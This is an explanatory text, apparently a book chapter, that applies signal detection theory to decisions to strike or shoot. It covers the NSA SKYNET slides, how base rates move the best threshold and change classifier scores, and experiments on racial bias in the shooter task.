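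The reply to the critics is that the slides don't show what the critics alleged. The researchers called their results preliminary and wrote that much work remained. They looked at the top 100 and top 500 scores, and nothing suggests that anyone acted on all 99,000 phones above the test threshold. A companion set of slides, published as The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists the courier models as one of many inputs, alongside travel routes, contacts and handset swapping, and includes a "human in the loop" to evaluate the results. The Reasoner notes that many people doubted that everyone at the NSA had missed so obvious a mistake, and that the slides may be a small fragment of the story. Nextgov adds that the purpose was unclear and may have been surveillance only.

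Grothoff and Porup had a reason to suspect that the list led to killings, since a former director of both the NSA and the CIA had said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". That remark shows that metadata played a part in some killings, but it doesn't connect this list to any of them. The critics' arithmetic is sounder than their conclusion about deaths. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* puts the total killed by drones at 2,500 to 4,000, which includes deaths from years of strikes before the 2012 slides, so its title could be true only if the program accounted for a large part of that total. If analysts used the list only to choose whose phone records to read next, a false positive did far less harm than a wrongful killing, and a precision of 10% might have been acceptable.

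### The best threshold moves too

The base rate also changes which threshold is best. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, combine the base rate, the payoffs and the error rates in one formula for expected value, and define the best threshold as the one that maximizes it. The likelihood-ratio rule gives the same answer for the running example. With a d′ of 2, a cost ratio of 9 to 1 and equal numbers of armed and unarmed men, the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9, and the best threshold is 2.1. If one man in a hundred is armed, the ratio has to exceed 99 × 9, or 891. The natural logarithm of 891 is 6.8, so the best threshold x solves 2x − 2 = 6.8 and is about 4.4.

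This example assumes a million men, 10,000 of them armed, and treats a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a miss.

| Policy | Armed men struck | Unarmed men struck | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never strike | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Keep the threshold at 2.1 | 4,600 | 17,700 | 165,000 |
| Raise the threshold to 4.4 | 83 | 5 | 9,966 |

A commander who keeps the old threshold does more than sixteen times as much harm as one who never strikes. Raising the threshold to 4.4 brings precision to 94%, but the system then detects under 1% of the armed men, and the benefit over never striking is 34 units out of 10,000. At this base rate the classifier is practically useless for choosing whom to strike, though it might still be good for choosing where to point a camera. A better sensor would help much more than a better threshold. With a d′ of 3, the best threshold is about 3.8 and the hit rate is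 22%.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on scores following a bell curve far into its tail. If they do, only about five or six unarmed men in a million score above a threshold of 4.4. Real scores may have fatter tails, and no ordinary test includes enough people to find out.

Letting the base rate move the threshold also raises a moral objection. Under the rule, an unarmed man in a place where half the men are armed has a 1.8% chance of being struck, about 3,000 times his risk where one man in a hundred is armed. He has done nothing to deserve the added risk; he only lives near fighters. A defender of the rule would correctly answer that a man with the same score is more likely to be armed there. But expected cost measures only the total, not how risk is distributed, so it can't settle whether it is fair for him to bear all of the added risk.

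### Correcting scores for a new base rate

If the score is a calibrated probability, the threshold can stay at 90% whatever the base rate, but then the scores have to change. Developers often train classifiers on balanced data, with as many targets as non-targets, and a classifier that has learned from such data gives probabilities for a world in which half of all cases are targets. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, set out the correction, which they call well known. The analyst multiplies the probability of each class by that class's new base rate divided by its base rate in the training data, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For two classes it is simplest in odds:

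corrected odds = classifier's odds × (new base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a case is a target. If half of the training cases were targets but only one real case in a hundred is, the corrected odds are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%. An operator who strikes people with a raw score of 0.9 would be striking non-targets about 92% of the time. The raw score would have to be about 0.999 for the corrected probability to reach 90%.

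The correction assumes that only the mix of targets and non-targets has changed, and that each group still looks as it did in training. That assumption fails if an army trains its classifier on city streets and then flies it over farmland at harvest time, when many more unarmed men will be carrying long tools. Their scores will rise, and adjusting for the base rate won't correct that.

Often nobody knows the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues propose a procedure that estimates it from the new scores. It starts with the training base rate, corrects every score, takes the average of the corrected scores as a new estimate of the base rate, and repeats until the estimate settles. They trained a neural network on 500 artificial cases of each class and tested it on sets of 1,000 where the base rate ran from 10% to 90%. When the true rate was 10%, the procedure estimated 14.7%, and the correction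 raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. This is a real gain, since a program that always answered "no" would have been right 90% of the time. They also give a statistical test for whether the base rate has changed, which detected a change in every run where there was one and in none where there wasn't.

But an error of 4.7 percentage points would matter far more if targets were rarer. If the true rate were 1% and the procedure estimated 5.7%, the operator would see 86% for a raw score of 0.99 that should have been corrected to 50%.

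### Why tests with half targets mislead

A test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets is cheap and measures both error rates efficiently. But its precision and accuracy can mislead when applied to the field. At a threshold of 1, the example system is 84% accurate both in such a test and where one man in a hundred is armed, though in the second case a system that never flagged anybody would be 99% accurate.

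Small tests also can't measure the very low false positive rates needed when targets are rare. If a test includes 500 unarmed men and the system flags none of them, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%, which would mean wrongly flagging 330,000 people in a population of 55 million. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take a test of about 30,000 unarmed men with no false positives. Spending a testing budget on huge numbers of ordinary non-targets is far more useful than spending it on a balanced set of targets and non-targets.

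If people make or check the decisions, a balanced test has a further flaw, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage-screening task, published by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in 2005, in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate four-fold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this effect, known as the low-prevalence effect, in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers. The effect is stronger at the base rates that matter most. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a luggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

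Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers' criterion rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, and d′ didn't reliably change. People could still tell targets from non-targets as well as before, but they were less willing to say "target". Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, so the true shift is probably smaller.

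Under the likelihood-ratio rule, the criterion should rise when targets are rare, so the searchers weren't simply being careless. A higher criterion becomes a problem when a miss is so harmful that the criterion should have stayed low, as it may be for a bomb in a suitcase. Researchers disagree about how easily training or better procedures can fix this. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that they could readily reduce the misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies, of which only one worked. That remedy inserted short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, but it also raised the number of false alarms.

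Feedback can affect the direction of the shift as well as its size. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers learned after every trial whether they were right. In some related experiments, people sorted ambiguous cases one at a time without feedback, and as one category became rarer they began to count milder cases as part of it. Broadening the category this way would be the more dangerous error for an analyst who watches for hostile behavior and seldom learns what happened to the people on the screen. It hasn't reliably appeared in visual search, where withholding feedback has in most cases only removed the usual reluctance to report a target.

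### When the records inflate the base rate

All of these corrections require an unbiased estimate of the base rate, which armed forces often make from their own records. Jo Becker and Scott Shane reported in The New York Times in 2012 that the Obama administration in effect counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Under such a rule, most false positives are recorded as correct identifications.

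In the running example, suppose that a force strikes at a threshold of 1 among 10,000 men, 100 of them armed. It kills 84 armed men and 1,584 unarmed ones and records all 1,668 as armed. From its records, the base rate appears to be about 17%, when it is really 1%. A careful commander with a cost ratio of 9 to 1 uses the recorded figure to work out the best threshold and gets 2.9, where the true base rate would give 4.4. Among the next 10,000 men, the commander expects 95% of the people struck to be armed. In fact the force kills about 18 armed men and 18 unarmed ones, and records all 36 as armed.

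## Race in shoot/don't-shoot experiments

In the experiments on rare targets, searchers moved their criterion while their ability to spot a target stayed about the same. A person can also use two criteria at once, a lower one for members of one group and a higher one for everyone else. Psychologists have tested for this since the early 2000s with a laboratory game called the shooter task.

Much of this research responded to the killing of Amadou Diallo, an unarmed 22-year-old West African immigrant. In February 1999, four plain-clothes officers looking for a rape suspect in the Bronx ordered him not to move. He reached into his pocket, and they fired 41 shots. Nobody can establish whether the officers would have waited a moment longer if he had been white, but researchers can show people hundreds of images of armed and unarmed Black and white men and count the mistakes they make for each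 race.

### The shooter task

Correll, Park and colleagues, in *The Police Officer's Dilemma* (2002), photographed ten Black and ten white young men. Each man appeared in four pictures, twice with a pistol or revolver and twice with a harmless object (a can, camera, phone or wallet). The researchers pasted the 80 figures onto photographs of parks, train stations and city sidewalks. A player saw one to four empty scenes, and then a man appeared in the last one. The player had to press "shoot" if the man held a gun and "don't shoot" otherwise.

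A hit earned 10 points and a correct rejection earned 5, while a false positive lost 20 and a miss lost 40. Compared with the right answer, shooting an unarmed man was therefore 25 points worse and not shooting an armed one was 50 points worse, a ratio of 1 to 2. The researchers chose these payoffs to imitate, weakly, the position of an officer whom a missed gunman might kill. Under the likelihood-ratio rule, a player with a d′ of 2.5 should hold a criterion of about −0.28, which means leaning somewhat toward shooting. Half of each group are armed, so the best criterion is the same for Black and white men, and a gap between the two criteria is a mistake under the game's scoring.

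Players also lost points for answering too slowly. The deadline was 850 milliseconds (ms) in most of the experiments, long enough for nearly everyone to answer correctly, and 630 ms in one designed to produce more errors. In that experiment, each point was worth a cent, and a perfect player could earn $20. Most of the players were white students at the University of Colorado.

| Players | Deadline | c, Black targets | c, white targets | d′, Black targets | d′, white targets |
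|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 students | 850 ms | −0.17 | −0.09 | 3.30 | 3.28 |
| 39 students | 630 ms | −0.24 | 0.03 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| 45 students | 850 ms | −0.02 | 0.07 | 3.54 | 3.56 |

In all three experiments, the criterion was lower for Black targets than for white targets, and d′ was nearly the same for both. At the 630 ms deadline, players shot about 16% of unarmed Black men and 12% of unarmed white men, and they failed to shoot 7% of armed Black men and 12% of armed white men. The total error rate was about 12% for each group, so an auditor who checked only overall accuracy would have found no difference.

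In the first experiment, players had 850 ms to respond and made mistakes on only about 4% of trials, so race mainly affected their speed. They shot armed Black men about 10 ms faster than armed white men, and took about 11 ms longer to decide not to shoot unarmed Black men than unarmed white men.

The 630 ms result depends partly on which images are included. An unusual number of players made errors on six images, and more than 90% of players shot the unarmed Black man in one of them. The figures above exclude these six. With them included, players still had a lower criterion for Black targets, but the racial difference in how often they shot unarmed men was no longer statistically significant.

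Among the 45 students, the size of the speed bias did not correlate with answers to questions about prejudice, but it did correlate, at 0.37, with how strongly a student believed that American culture stereotypes Black people as violent. A fourth experiment, run in Denver bus stations, malls and food courts, found about the same speed bias in 25 Black adults and 21 white adults. Correll and his co-authors concluded that knowing a stereotype can be enough to produce the bias, even in someone who rejects it. The results fit that conclusion, but the fourth experiment's samples were small enough that it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

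### Criterion or discriminability

Keith Payne's experiments of 2001 used a simpler task. A Black or white face flashed on a screen, and a moment later the participant had to say whether a pictured object was a gun or a hand tool. Participants identified guns faster after a Black face and tools faster after a white one, and in one of the two experiments they also identified tools more accurately after a white face. Payne analyzed the errors with a method called process dissociation. It assumes that a person either manages to respond to the object itself, with probability K, or fails to and falls back on habit, in which case the person says "gun" with probability G. This gives two equations:

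hit rate = K + (1 − K)G

false positive rate = (1 − K)G

Subtracting the rate at which players shot unarmed targets from the rate at which they shot armed ones gives K, the probability that they responded to the object. Either rate then gives G, the probability that they shot when they didn't respond to the object. In Correll's experiment with the 630 ms deadline, K was 76% for both Black and white targets, but G was 69% for Black targets and 49% for white ones. Payne's method and signal detection theory both indicate that race affected these players' readiness to shoot but not their ability to recognize the object.

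Anthony Greenwald, Mark Oakes and Hunter Hoffman (2003) reported a different pattern. Players in their virtual-reality game had to shoot armed criminals, give a safety signal to armed fellow officers and do nothing to citizens with harmless objects. In one version the criminals were Black and the officers white, and in the other the roles were reversed. Players were readier to treat an object as a gun when a Black man held it, as in Correll's game. They were also worse at telling guns from harmless objects when Black men held them (a lower d′). Both effects led them to shoot more Black men by mistake.

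The two faults need different remedies. Suppose the operator in the running example, where d′ is 2, uses a threshold of 1 for white men and 0.73 for Black men. The operator then strikes 16% of unarmed white men and 23% of unarmed Black men, and misses 16% of armed white men and 10% of armed Black men. Using one threshold for everybody removes both differences without a better camera or new information.

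Suppose the operator distinguishes armed from unarmed Black men less well, with a d′ of 1.5. With the threshold midway between the two curves for each group, the operator mistakes 23% of unarmed Black men for armed and misses 23% of armed ones, while both rates are 16% for white men. The operator can raise the threshold for Black men until the false positive rates match, but will then miss 31% of armed Black men. No threshold for Black men makes both rates equal to those for white men. That requires the operator to distinguish armed from unarmed Black men better, for example with better light, a longer look, or more practice on the cases the operator gets wrong.

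### Police officers and civilians

Students are a poor guide to how police officers behave. *Across the Thin Blue Line* (Correll, Park and colleagues, 2007) therefore compared 124 Denver police officers, 113 officers from 14 states who were attending a training seminar, and 127 Denver residents approached at motor vehicle offices. The researchers later repeated the comparison with a 630 ms response limit, using 31 officers and 45 residents.

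| Group | Deadline | c, Black targets | c, white targets | d′, Black targets | d′, white targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denver residents | 850 ms | −0.09 | −0.03 | 3.12 | 3.24 |
| Denver officers | 850 ms | −0.03 | 0.01 | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Officers from 14 states | 850 ms | 0.01 | 0.01 | 3.42 | 3.43 |
| Denver residents | 630 ms | −0.30 | −0.19 | 1.39 | 1.47 |
| Denver officers | 630 ms | −0.07 | −0.12 | 2.39 | 2.17 |

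At 850 ms, all three groups showed similar racial bias in speed. They were 8 to 12 ms faster to shoot armed Black men than armed white men, and 13 to 16 ms faster to decide not to shoot unarmed white men than unarmed Black men. The residents' criterion for shooting was significantly lower for Black targets at both deadlines. Among the Denver officers, the difference in criterion at 850 ms was small and fell just short of significance, and there was no difference in the national sample.

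The evidence that police officers are less biased than the public in whom they decide to shoot is weaker than it looks in the table. At 850 ms, the size of the criterion gap did not differ significantly across the three groups, and at 630 ms the difference between officers and residents was borderline significant. The evidence that officers have a higher d′ is much stronger. The 630 ms averages correspond to residents shooting about 35% of unarmed Black men and 29% of unarmed white men, and officers shooting about 13% and 17%, respectively. The gap between officers and residents is larger than the gap between the races within either group.

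Among the officers from 14 states, the speed bias was larger for those who served in bigger cities, in areas with more violent crime, and in areas where a larger share of residents were Black, but the criterion gap was not. Correll and his co-authors suggest that working in such places reinforces the stereotype, which slows an officer's response to an unarmed Black man, while training keeps it from affecting the final decision. The officers' answers on racial attitudes are of little use in testing this explanation, because several told the researchers they would not answer honestly.

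In a test of the effect of training, 58 students played two rounds on one day and two more 48 hours later. The criterion gap disappeared in the second round on each day but returned at the start of the second day. The speed bias never changed. The effect of fifteen minutes of practice evidently doesn't last, though the effect of an academy's 72 hours of weapons training might.

Practice may also fail to reduce bias when people are busy with another task. Singh, Axt and colleagues (2020), in *When Practice Fails to Reduce Racial Bias in the Decision to Shoot*, trained some students on 116 trials and then had them play while judging spoken numbers. In the hardest condition, players had to say whether each number was higher or lower than the one before. The extra task eliminated the benefit of training, and racial bias grew. The result suggests that trained players need effort to control the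 stereotype, and that they may have little effort to spare in a real confrontation.

Other studies of police officers have had mixed results. In one, officers showed bias in the first 80 trials but none in the next 80. Another found no bias. In a third, officers from special units had a lower criterion for shooting Black targets than white ones, and this gap was larger than among patrol officers or civilians.

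### Pooling 42 studies

Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin combined the results of 42 studies in *Is the Evidence from Racial Bias Shooting Task Studies a Smoking Gun?* (2015). For each of five measures of bias, they expressed the difference between Black and white targets in standard deviations.

| Measure | Pooled difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Time to shoot an armed target | 0.13 faster for Black targets | 0.06 to 0.19 |
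| Time to spare an unarmed target | 0.11 slower for Black targets | 0.05 to 0.18 |
| Criterion | 0.19 lower for Black targets | 0.01 to 0.37 |
| False positive rate | no reliable difference | |
| Discriminability | no reliable difference | |

The pooled effects are small. In Correll's original experiment at 630 ms, the criterion gap was about 0.9 standard deviations, more than four times the pooled figure, and the interval around the pooled figure almost reaches zero. The discriminability result is evidence against generalizing the d′ effect found by Greenwald and his colleagues. The lack of an overall difference in false positives is more surprising, since mistaken shootings of unarmed Black men prompted the research. Mekawi and Bresin did find a higher false positive rate for Black targets in states with permissive gun laws.

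A lower criterion should produce more false positives unless something else offsets it, so the two results are somewhat hard to reconcile. The effect may lie mostly in decisions about armed men. Correll's players at 630 ms showed a larger racial difference in misses than in false positives. In a more recent and larger experiment, *Pulling away from the trigger*, participants were more likely to shoot armed Black men than armed white men but treated unarmed men of both races alike. A player who misses fewer armed Black men than armed white men will have a lower c for Black targets, even if unarmed Black men are no more likely to be shot than unarmed white men. Readers therefore need the two error rates as well as the published criterion to tell whom a bias harms.

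In a 2015 KBIA interview, Mekawi warned that people who don't consider themselves prejudiced may still act with prejudice in split-second decisions in the real world. The pooled studies can't establish that, because they measure button presses. They also don't settle what causes the bias. Pacific Standard's *Many Are Quicker to Shoot If the Target Is Black* noted that researchers agreed much less about the cause than about whether the bias exists.

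### Evidence that builds up over time

Signal detection theory assumes that the player makes each decision by comparing a single observation with a criterion. It doesn't model time, so it can't explain why race affects response times under one deadline and errors under another. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* (Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson, 2017) uses a diffusion model, which predicts both the choice and the time it takes.

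1. The player's evidence starts somewhere between two boundaries, "shoot" at the top and "don't shoot" at the bottom.
2. Each moment of looking adds a little noisy evidence. A gun pushes the total upward on average and a phone pushes it downward. The average speed and direction of this movement is the drift rate.
3. When the total reaches a boundary, the player chooses that option.
4. The time needed to see the picture and press the button is added to the time spent deciding.

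The distance between the boundaries sets the balance between speed and accuracy. Players under time pressure should bring the boundaries closer together, which makes them decide sooner but lets noise carry them to the wrong boundary more often. The estimated distance did shrink, from 1.36 with an 850 ms deadline to 1.10 with 750 ms and about 1.0 with 630 ms. This explains how one underlying bias can slow players' answers when they have time and cause wrong answers when they don't.

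Race could affect such a decision at several points. A player who is more ready to shoot Black men would start closer to the "shoot" boundary for a Black man, before weighing any evidence about the object. The player would have to notice the man's race first, which may be possible. *Police Officer's Dilemma*, from Correll's laboratory at the University of Colorado Boulder, reports that players' brain activity differs between Black and white targets about 230 ms after the man appears. Alternatively, the player could treat race as evidence, which would change the drift rate, so that a gun looks more like a gun in a Black man's hand, or a phone less like a phone.

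Pleskac and colleagues found that the target's race changed the drift rate, which is how fast evidence builds up toward a decision. In their first experiment, 56 white students played with an 850 ms deadline, and evidence for shooting built up faster when a Black man held the gun than when a white man did. The difference was 0.62 on the model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.96. In the second, with 116 students and a 630 ms deadline, the difference was 0.34. The third, with 38 students, showed no difference for guns, but harmless objects gave weaker evidence against shooting when Black men held them. None of the three showed a starting point closer to "shoot" for Black targets. In the first experiment, the starting point was slightly further from "shoot" for Black targets, and players shot fewer unarmed Black men than unarmed white men.

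Race affected the evidence for guns in one experiment and for harmless objects in a later one, so the finding that race affects the evidence is more secure than any claim about which object is involved. Another limitation is that all the participants were white students. Still, the model showed a racial difference in the first experiment, while a signal detection analysis of the same data found no credible shift in criterion.

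The diffusion model also affects how we should read the earlier results. Suppose the operator in the running example keeps the threshold at 1 for everybody, but sees every Black man as more threatening than a white man holding the same object, by 0.27 on the score scale. The operator then strikes 23% of unarmed Black men and misses 10% of armed ones. An operator who sees everyone accurately but lowers the threshold to 0.73 for Black men has the same error rates. In both cases d′ is 2 and c is −0.27, because c measures the threshold's position relative to the two curves and can't show whether the threshold or the curves moved. A lower measured criterion therefore doesn't show that the operator lowered the threshold.

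An unarmed man faces the same danger whether the operator has lowered the bar for shooting or has an inflated impression of the threat, but the remedies differ. If the operator has lowered the bar, an instruction to apply the same standard to everyone addresses the cause. An operator whose impressions are inflated may already believe they are applying the same standard, and will do better with a clearer view of the object or less information about the man holding it.

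### Arab and white targets in Germany

Nearly all of this research concerns Black and white men in the United States. Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Shooter biases and stereotypes among police and civilians*, adapted the game for Germany by replacing some of the faces with portraits of Arab men. In their first experiment, 230 students at a Hamburg police academy and 100 civilians played with a 630 ms deadline. The criterion did not differ meaningfully between Arab targets (−0.16) and white ones (−0.14), and neither group showed a bias in speed or errors. When 134 other police students and 156 civilians played with an 850 ms deadline, a bias appeared in speed, errors and the criterion, which was −0.05 for Arab targets and 0.01 for white ones. The bias was about as large among the police students as among the civilians. A further 191 civilians who played online at 850 ms showed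 the same pattern.

This is odd because in Colorado a shorter deadline made the bias show up in errors. But the researchers changed more than the deadline for the later experiments. They kept only the ten Arab and ten white faces that people had rated most typical, and they corrected a programming error that had given players uneven numbers of armed and unarmed men. Any of these changes could have made the bias appear. The first experiment was also very hard, with error rates of 30% for the police students and 35% for the civilians. The results show that the bias can occur among German police students, but not that a longer deadline produces it.

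At 850 ms, error rates again differed between Arab and white men only when the men were armed. Police students and civilians together failed to shoot 6% of armed Arab men and 10% of armed white men, but shot 11% of the unarmed men in each group. They were also slightly better at telling armed from unarmed men when the men were Arab (d′ = 3.27) than when they were white (d′ = 3.14), as we would expect if a gun looked more like a gun in an Arab man's hand.

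The participants held measurable anti-Muslim attitudes, and on some measures the police students' attitudes were more negative than the civilians'. None of these attitudes predicted how biased a person was in the game. Stelter and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the bias reflects widely shared cultural knowledge, or that the game measures each person's bias too imprecisely for a correlation to appear.

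Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, tested 208 police officers from southern Germany and 237 civilians online, with an 850 ms deadline. The criterion, or threshold for deciding to shoot, was lower for Arab than for white targets by 0.07 among the officers and 0.06 among the civilians. Participants missed fewer armed Arab men than armed white men but did not shoot significantly more unarmed Arab men than unarmed white men. The criterion was close to zero for Arab men and above zero for white men, which means participants were neutral about shooting Arab men and reluctant to shoot white men.

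The researchers also asked whether a few officers accounted for the average bias. The officers' scores roughly followed a bell curve, and they concluded that the bias was not confined to a small subset. That conclusion goes further than the data can support. The scores had a mean of 0.07 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so on a bell curve about four in ten officers would have scored as readier to shoot white men. Each officer made only 80 decisions, so much of the spread must be chance, which would produce a bell-shaped spread even if a minority of the officers held most of the real bias.

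### More realistic simulators

A longer-running dispute is whether these findings apply outside the laboratory. In the shooter task, half the men are armed, nobody moves or speaks, and the player must decide in under a second. An officer on the street can often see how a suspect behaves, give orders and take cover.

Lois James, Bryan Vila and Kenn Daratha (2013) used a simulator in which participants faced life-size filmed encounters and fired modified handguns. In three experiments, participants took longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white or Hispanic ones. When they made mistakes, they were more likely to shoot unarmed white suspects than unarmed Black ones. James, Stephen James and Vila (2016) then tested 80 patrol officers. Separate tests indicated that the officers associated Black people with threat, yet they were slower to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones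 and less likely to shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed white ones. The researchers suggested that people hesitate because they worry about the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black person.

This result casts serious doubt on predictions of police shootings from button presses. But the simulator's greater realism has drawbacks. A filmed encounter takes much longer than a photograph, so each participant faces fewer encounters, and two films can differ in an actor's movements or manner as well as in race. Correll's team could show men of both races with the same objects in the same poses, which is the main advantage of their artificial game. Officers in a simulator also know that researchers are watching them. If fear of consequences causes the hesitation, being watched may increase it, although officers on patrol are often filmed too.

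Criminologist Lorie Fridell, responding to the 2016 study in the same journal, called for training to reduce "counter bias" as well as bias. An officer who waits longer to shoot because a gunman is Black is also letting race affect the decision, and may die as a result.

The two bodies of evidence may conflict less than they seem to. In two of the diffusion-model experiments, the students set their decision boundaries further apart for Black targets, or tended to, so they needed more evidence before deciding either way. They were treating race as evidence of danger while also compensating for it. Simulators give people seconds rather than fractions of a second, which leaves more time to compensate. If compensating takes effort, as the experiment with spoken numbers suggests, it could fail in a chaotic encounter that neither kind of study reproduces, though nobody has shown how often that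 happens.

US Justice Department figures that Correll and his colleagues cite show that police killed Black suspects at about five times the rate of white suspects, relative to population. Some sociologists attribute the gap to biased officers, and others to differences in crime rates or to the neighborhoods where police confront people. Per-capita rates can't distinguish between these explanations, because even officers who hesitated longer before shooting Black suspects could produce such a gap if they confronted Black people much more often.

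## Context, prior information and time pressure in decisions to shoot

Participants in the basic shooter task know nothing about a man until he appears on the screen, but a police officer usually knows why somebody called, what sort of neighborhood it is, and often whether the caller mentioned a weapon. These facts can change how readily the officer shoots, even when the object in the man's hand looks the same.

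### Payoffs and the share of armed men

The simplest way to move a criterion is to change the stakes. Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac (2018), in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot*, had 102 women students play the game under two scoring systems with a 650 ms deadline. In one system, shooting an armed man earned 25 points and failing to shoot him lost 25, while a decision about an unarmed man gained or lost only 5. The other system swapped these values. Students shot 39% of unarmed men when the points favored shooting and 21% when they favored restraint, and they failed to shoot 19% and 40% of armed men, respectively. Those averages imply a c of about −0.3 and +0.3, with d′ a little above 1 both times. The best criteria were about −1.4 and +1.5, so the students moved their criterion in the right direction but only about a fifth of the way.

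The share of armed men should move the criterion too. In nearly all shooter tasks, half the men hold guns. If only a quarter do, the best threshold in the running example rises by 0.55. *The Impact of Gun Prevalence and Background Race on Racial Bias* (D'Addario, 2018) tested 112 undergraduates on tasks where guns appeared in 25%, 50% or 75% of trials. When guns were rarer, players generally shot fewer unarmed men, as the likelihood-ratio rule predicts. But racial bias generally grew, with players shooting armed Black men faster than armed white men and missing fewer of them. Perhaps race does more to shape a player's expectations when most men are unarmed. The result needs repeating because it comes from one master's thesis, which also varied the race of bystanders.

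Players also learn which group is more often armed. D'Addario describes a 2007 experiment in which Correll's team raised the share of Black men with guns. Players learned this pattern, which was accurate within the game, and became more biased against Black men.

Training can teach officers a false base rate. An officer who has spent days in a simulator where suspects usually draw guns may expect guns on the street. Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019) note in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making* that most police encounters end without violence, and recommend more training scenarios that end well.

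### Dangerous-looking neighborhoods

Correll, Wittenbrink and colleagues (2010), in *Dangerous enough*, pasted the usual armed and unarmed men onto two sets of backgrounds. One set showed parks, apartment buildings and train stations, and the other showed dilapidated buildings, dumpsters and graffiti-covered subway stations. In pilot tests, students found objects about equally fast in both sets but rated the second as more dangerous (6.25 against 3.30 on a nine-point scale). Fifty-five students, none of them Black, then played both versions with a 630 ms deadline.

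| Background | Men | Unarmed men shot | Armed men missed | c | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | White | 13% | 14% | 0.04 | 2.42 |
| Neutral | Black | 16% | 10% | −0.11 | 2.53 |
| Dangerous | White | 15% | 11% | −0.06 | 2.49 |
| Dangerous | Black | 15% | 10% | −0.10 | 2.53 |

The racial gap closed because players became more ready to shoot white men, while their readiness to shoot Black men hardly changed. An auditor who measured only the gap would call this an improvement. Correll and his co-authors concluded that one obvious sign of danger is enough to make people defensive, and that further signs add little. D'Addario reports a similar result for clothing. Players were more ready to shoot Black men than white men when both wore suits, but they were about as ready to shoot men of either race in plain T-shirts as Black men in suits.

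The evidence for the neighborhood effect is fairly weak. The researchers left out two players with extreme results, and the effect on the criterion is no longer statistically significant when those two are included. Johnson and colleagues also cite two later studies as contrary evidence.

In this game, half the men were armed in every setting, so lowering the criterion for shooting in front of a graffitied wall was a mistake, though it might not be on a real street. Correll and colleagues cite a study of 24 police beats in Indiana and Florida, where officers used more force against Black suspects, but the difference disappeared once the analysts controlled for neighborhood disadvantage. Officers there may have been responding to places rather than race. Even then, a Black resident of a poor neighborhood would face more force, and the analysis doesn't establish whether the neighborhood was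 dangerous enough to justify it.

### What dispatchers tell officers

In November 2014, a 911 caller reported a Black male on some swings pointing a gun at people. The dispatcher did not pass on the caller's remarks that the gun was "probably fake" and that the person holding it was "probably a juvenile". The officer who responded shot 12-year-old Tamir Rice, who had been playing with an airsoft pistol, within seconds of arriving. Johnson and colleagues used The Guardian's database of police shootings to estimate that officers had information from a dispatcher in 64% of cases, and that in 55% it covered whether the person was armed.

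They then added a simple version of dispatch to the shooter task. Before each man appeared, a message gave his race, always correctly, and on half of the trials it added that he was armed. The man was actually armed on 75% of the trials with that warning and 25% of those without it. In a first experiment, 102 students and 51 police officers received these messages on every trial and showed no racial bias. In a second, 118 students played both with and without messages, and 100 officers were each randomly assigned to one version.

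| Players (second experiment) | Message | Unarmed men shot | Armed men missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Race only | 19% | 33% |
| Students | Race and "armed" | 29% | 19% |
| Officers | Race only | 13% | 25% |
| Officers | Race and "armed" | 22% | 15% |

The officers were about 1.6 times as likely to shoot an unarmed man if the message wrongly described him as armed. Even so, they underreacted to the warning. Their decision criterion (c) fell by 0.36, from about 0.22 to −0.14, while their sensitivity (d′) stayed near 1.8. Given how often the warnings were right, the best shift was about 1.2, however the two kinds of error were weighted.

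The students made mistakes on about 22% of trials, whether or not they received messages from the dispatcher. If they had made the best possible use of the warnings, counting both kinds of error as equally bad, their error rate would have fallen to about 18%, but they would have shot about half of the unarmed men whom the dispatcher called armed.

#### The effect on racial bias

Without messages, students shot 23% of unarmed Black men and 18% of unarmed white men. With messages, the difference disappeared. The diffusion model treats a decision as evidence building up from a starting point until it reaches a boundary. Without messages, the officers' starting point was slightly closer to "shoot" for Black men, by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. But they shot unarmed Black men only 1.8 percentage points more often than unarmed white men, which was not a significant difference. Johnson and colleagues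 explain that the officers were better than students at recognizing objects and demanded more evidence before deciding, so a small difference in starting point rarely changed the outcome. In their simulations, its effect shrank to zero as the boundaries moved further apart. They expect the effect to appear in decisions under greater time pressure, though they didn't test that on officers.

The officers' starting bias was no longer detectable when they received messages. The evidence that messages remove bias is firmer for students, because the estimates for officers were imprecise. With the "armed" warning, the officers' estimates were compatible with a bias as large as the one without any message. The researchers note that they never tested race information alone, because a message that mentioned only race implied that the man was probably unarmed. They suggest that messages may reduce bias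 because two seconds' notice gives people time to control a stereotype, or because any advance information makes the scene less ambiguous.

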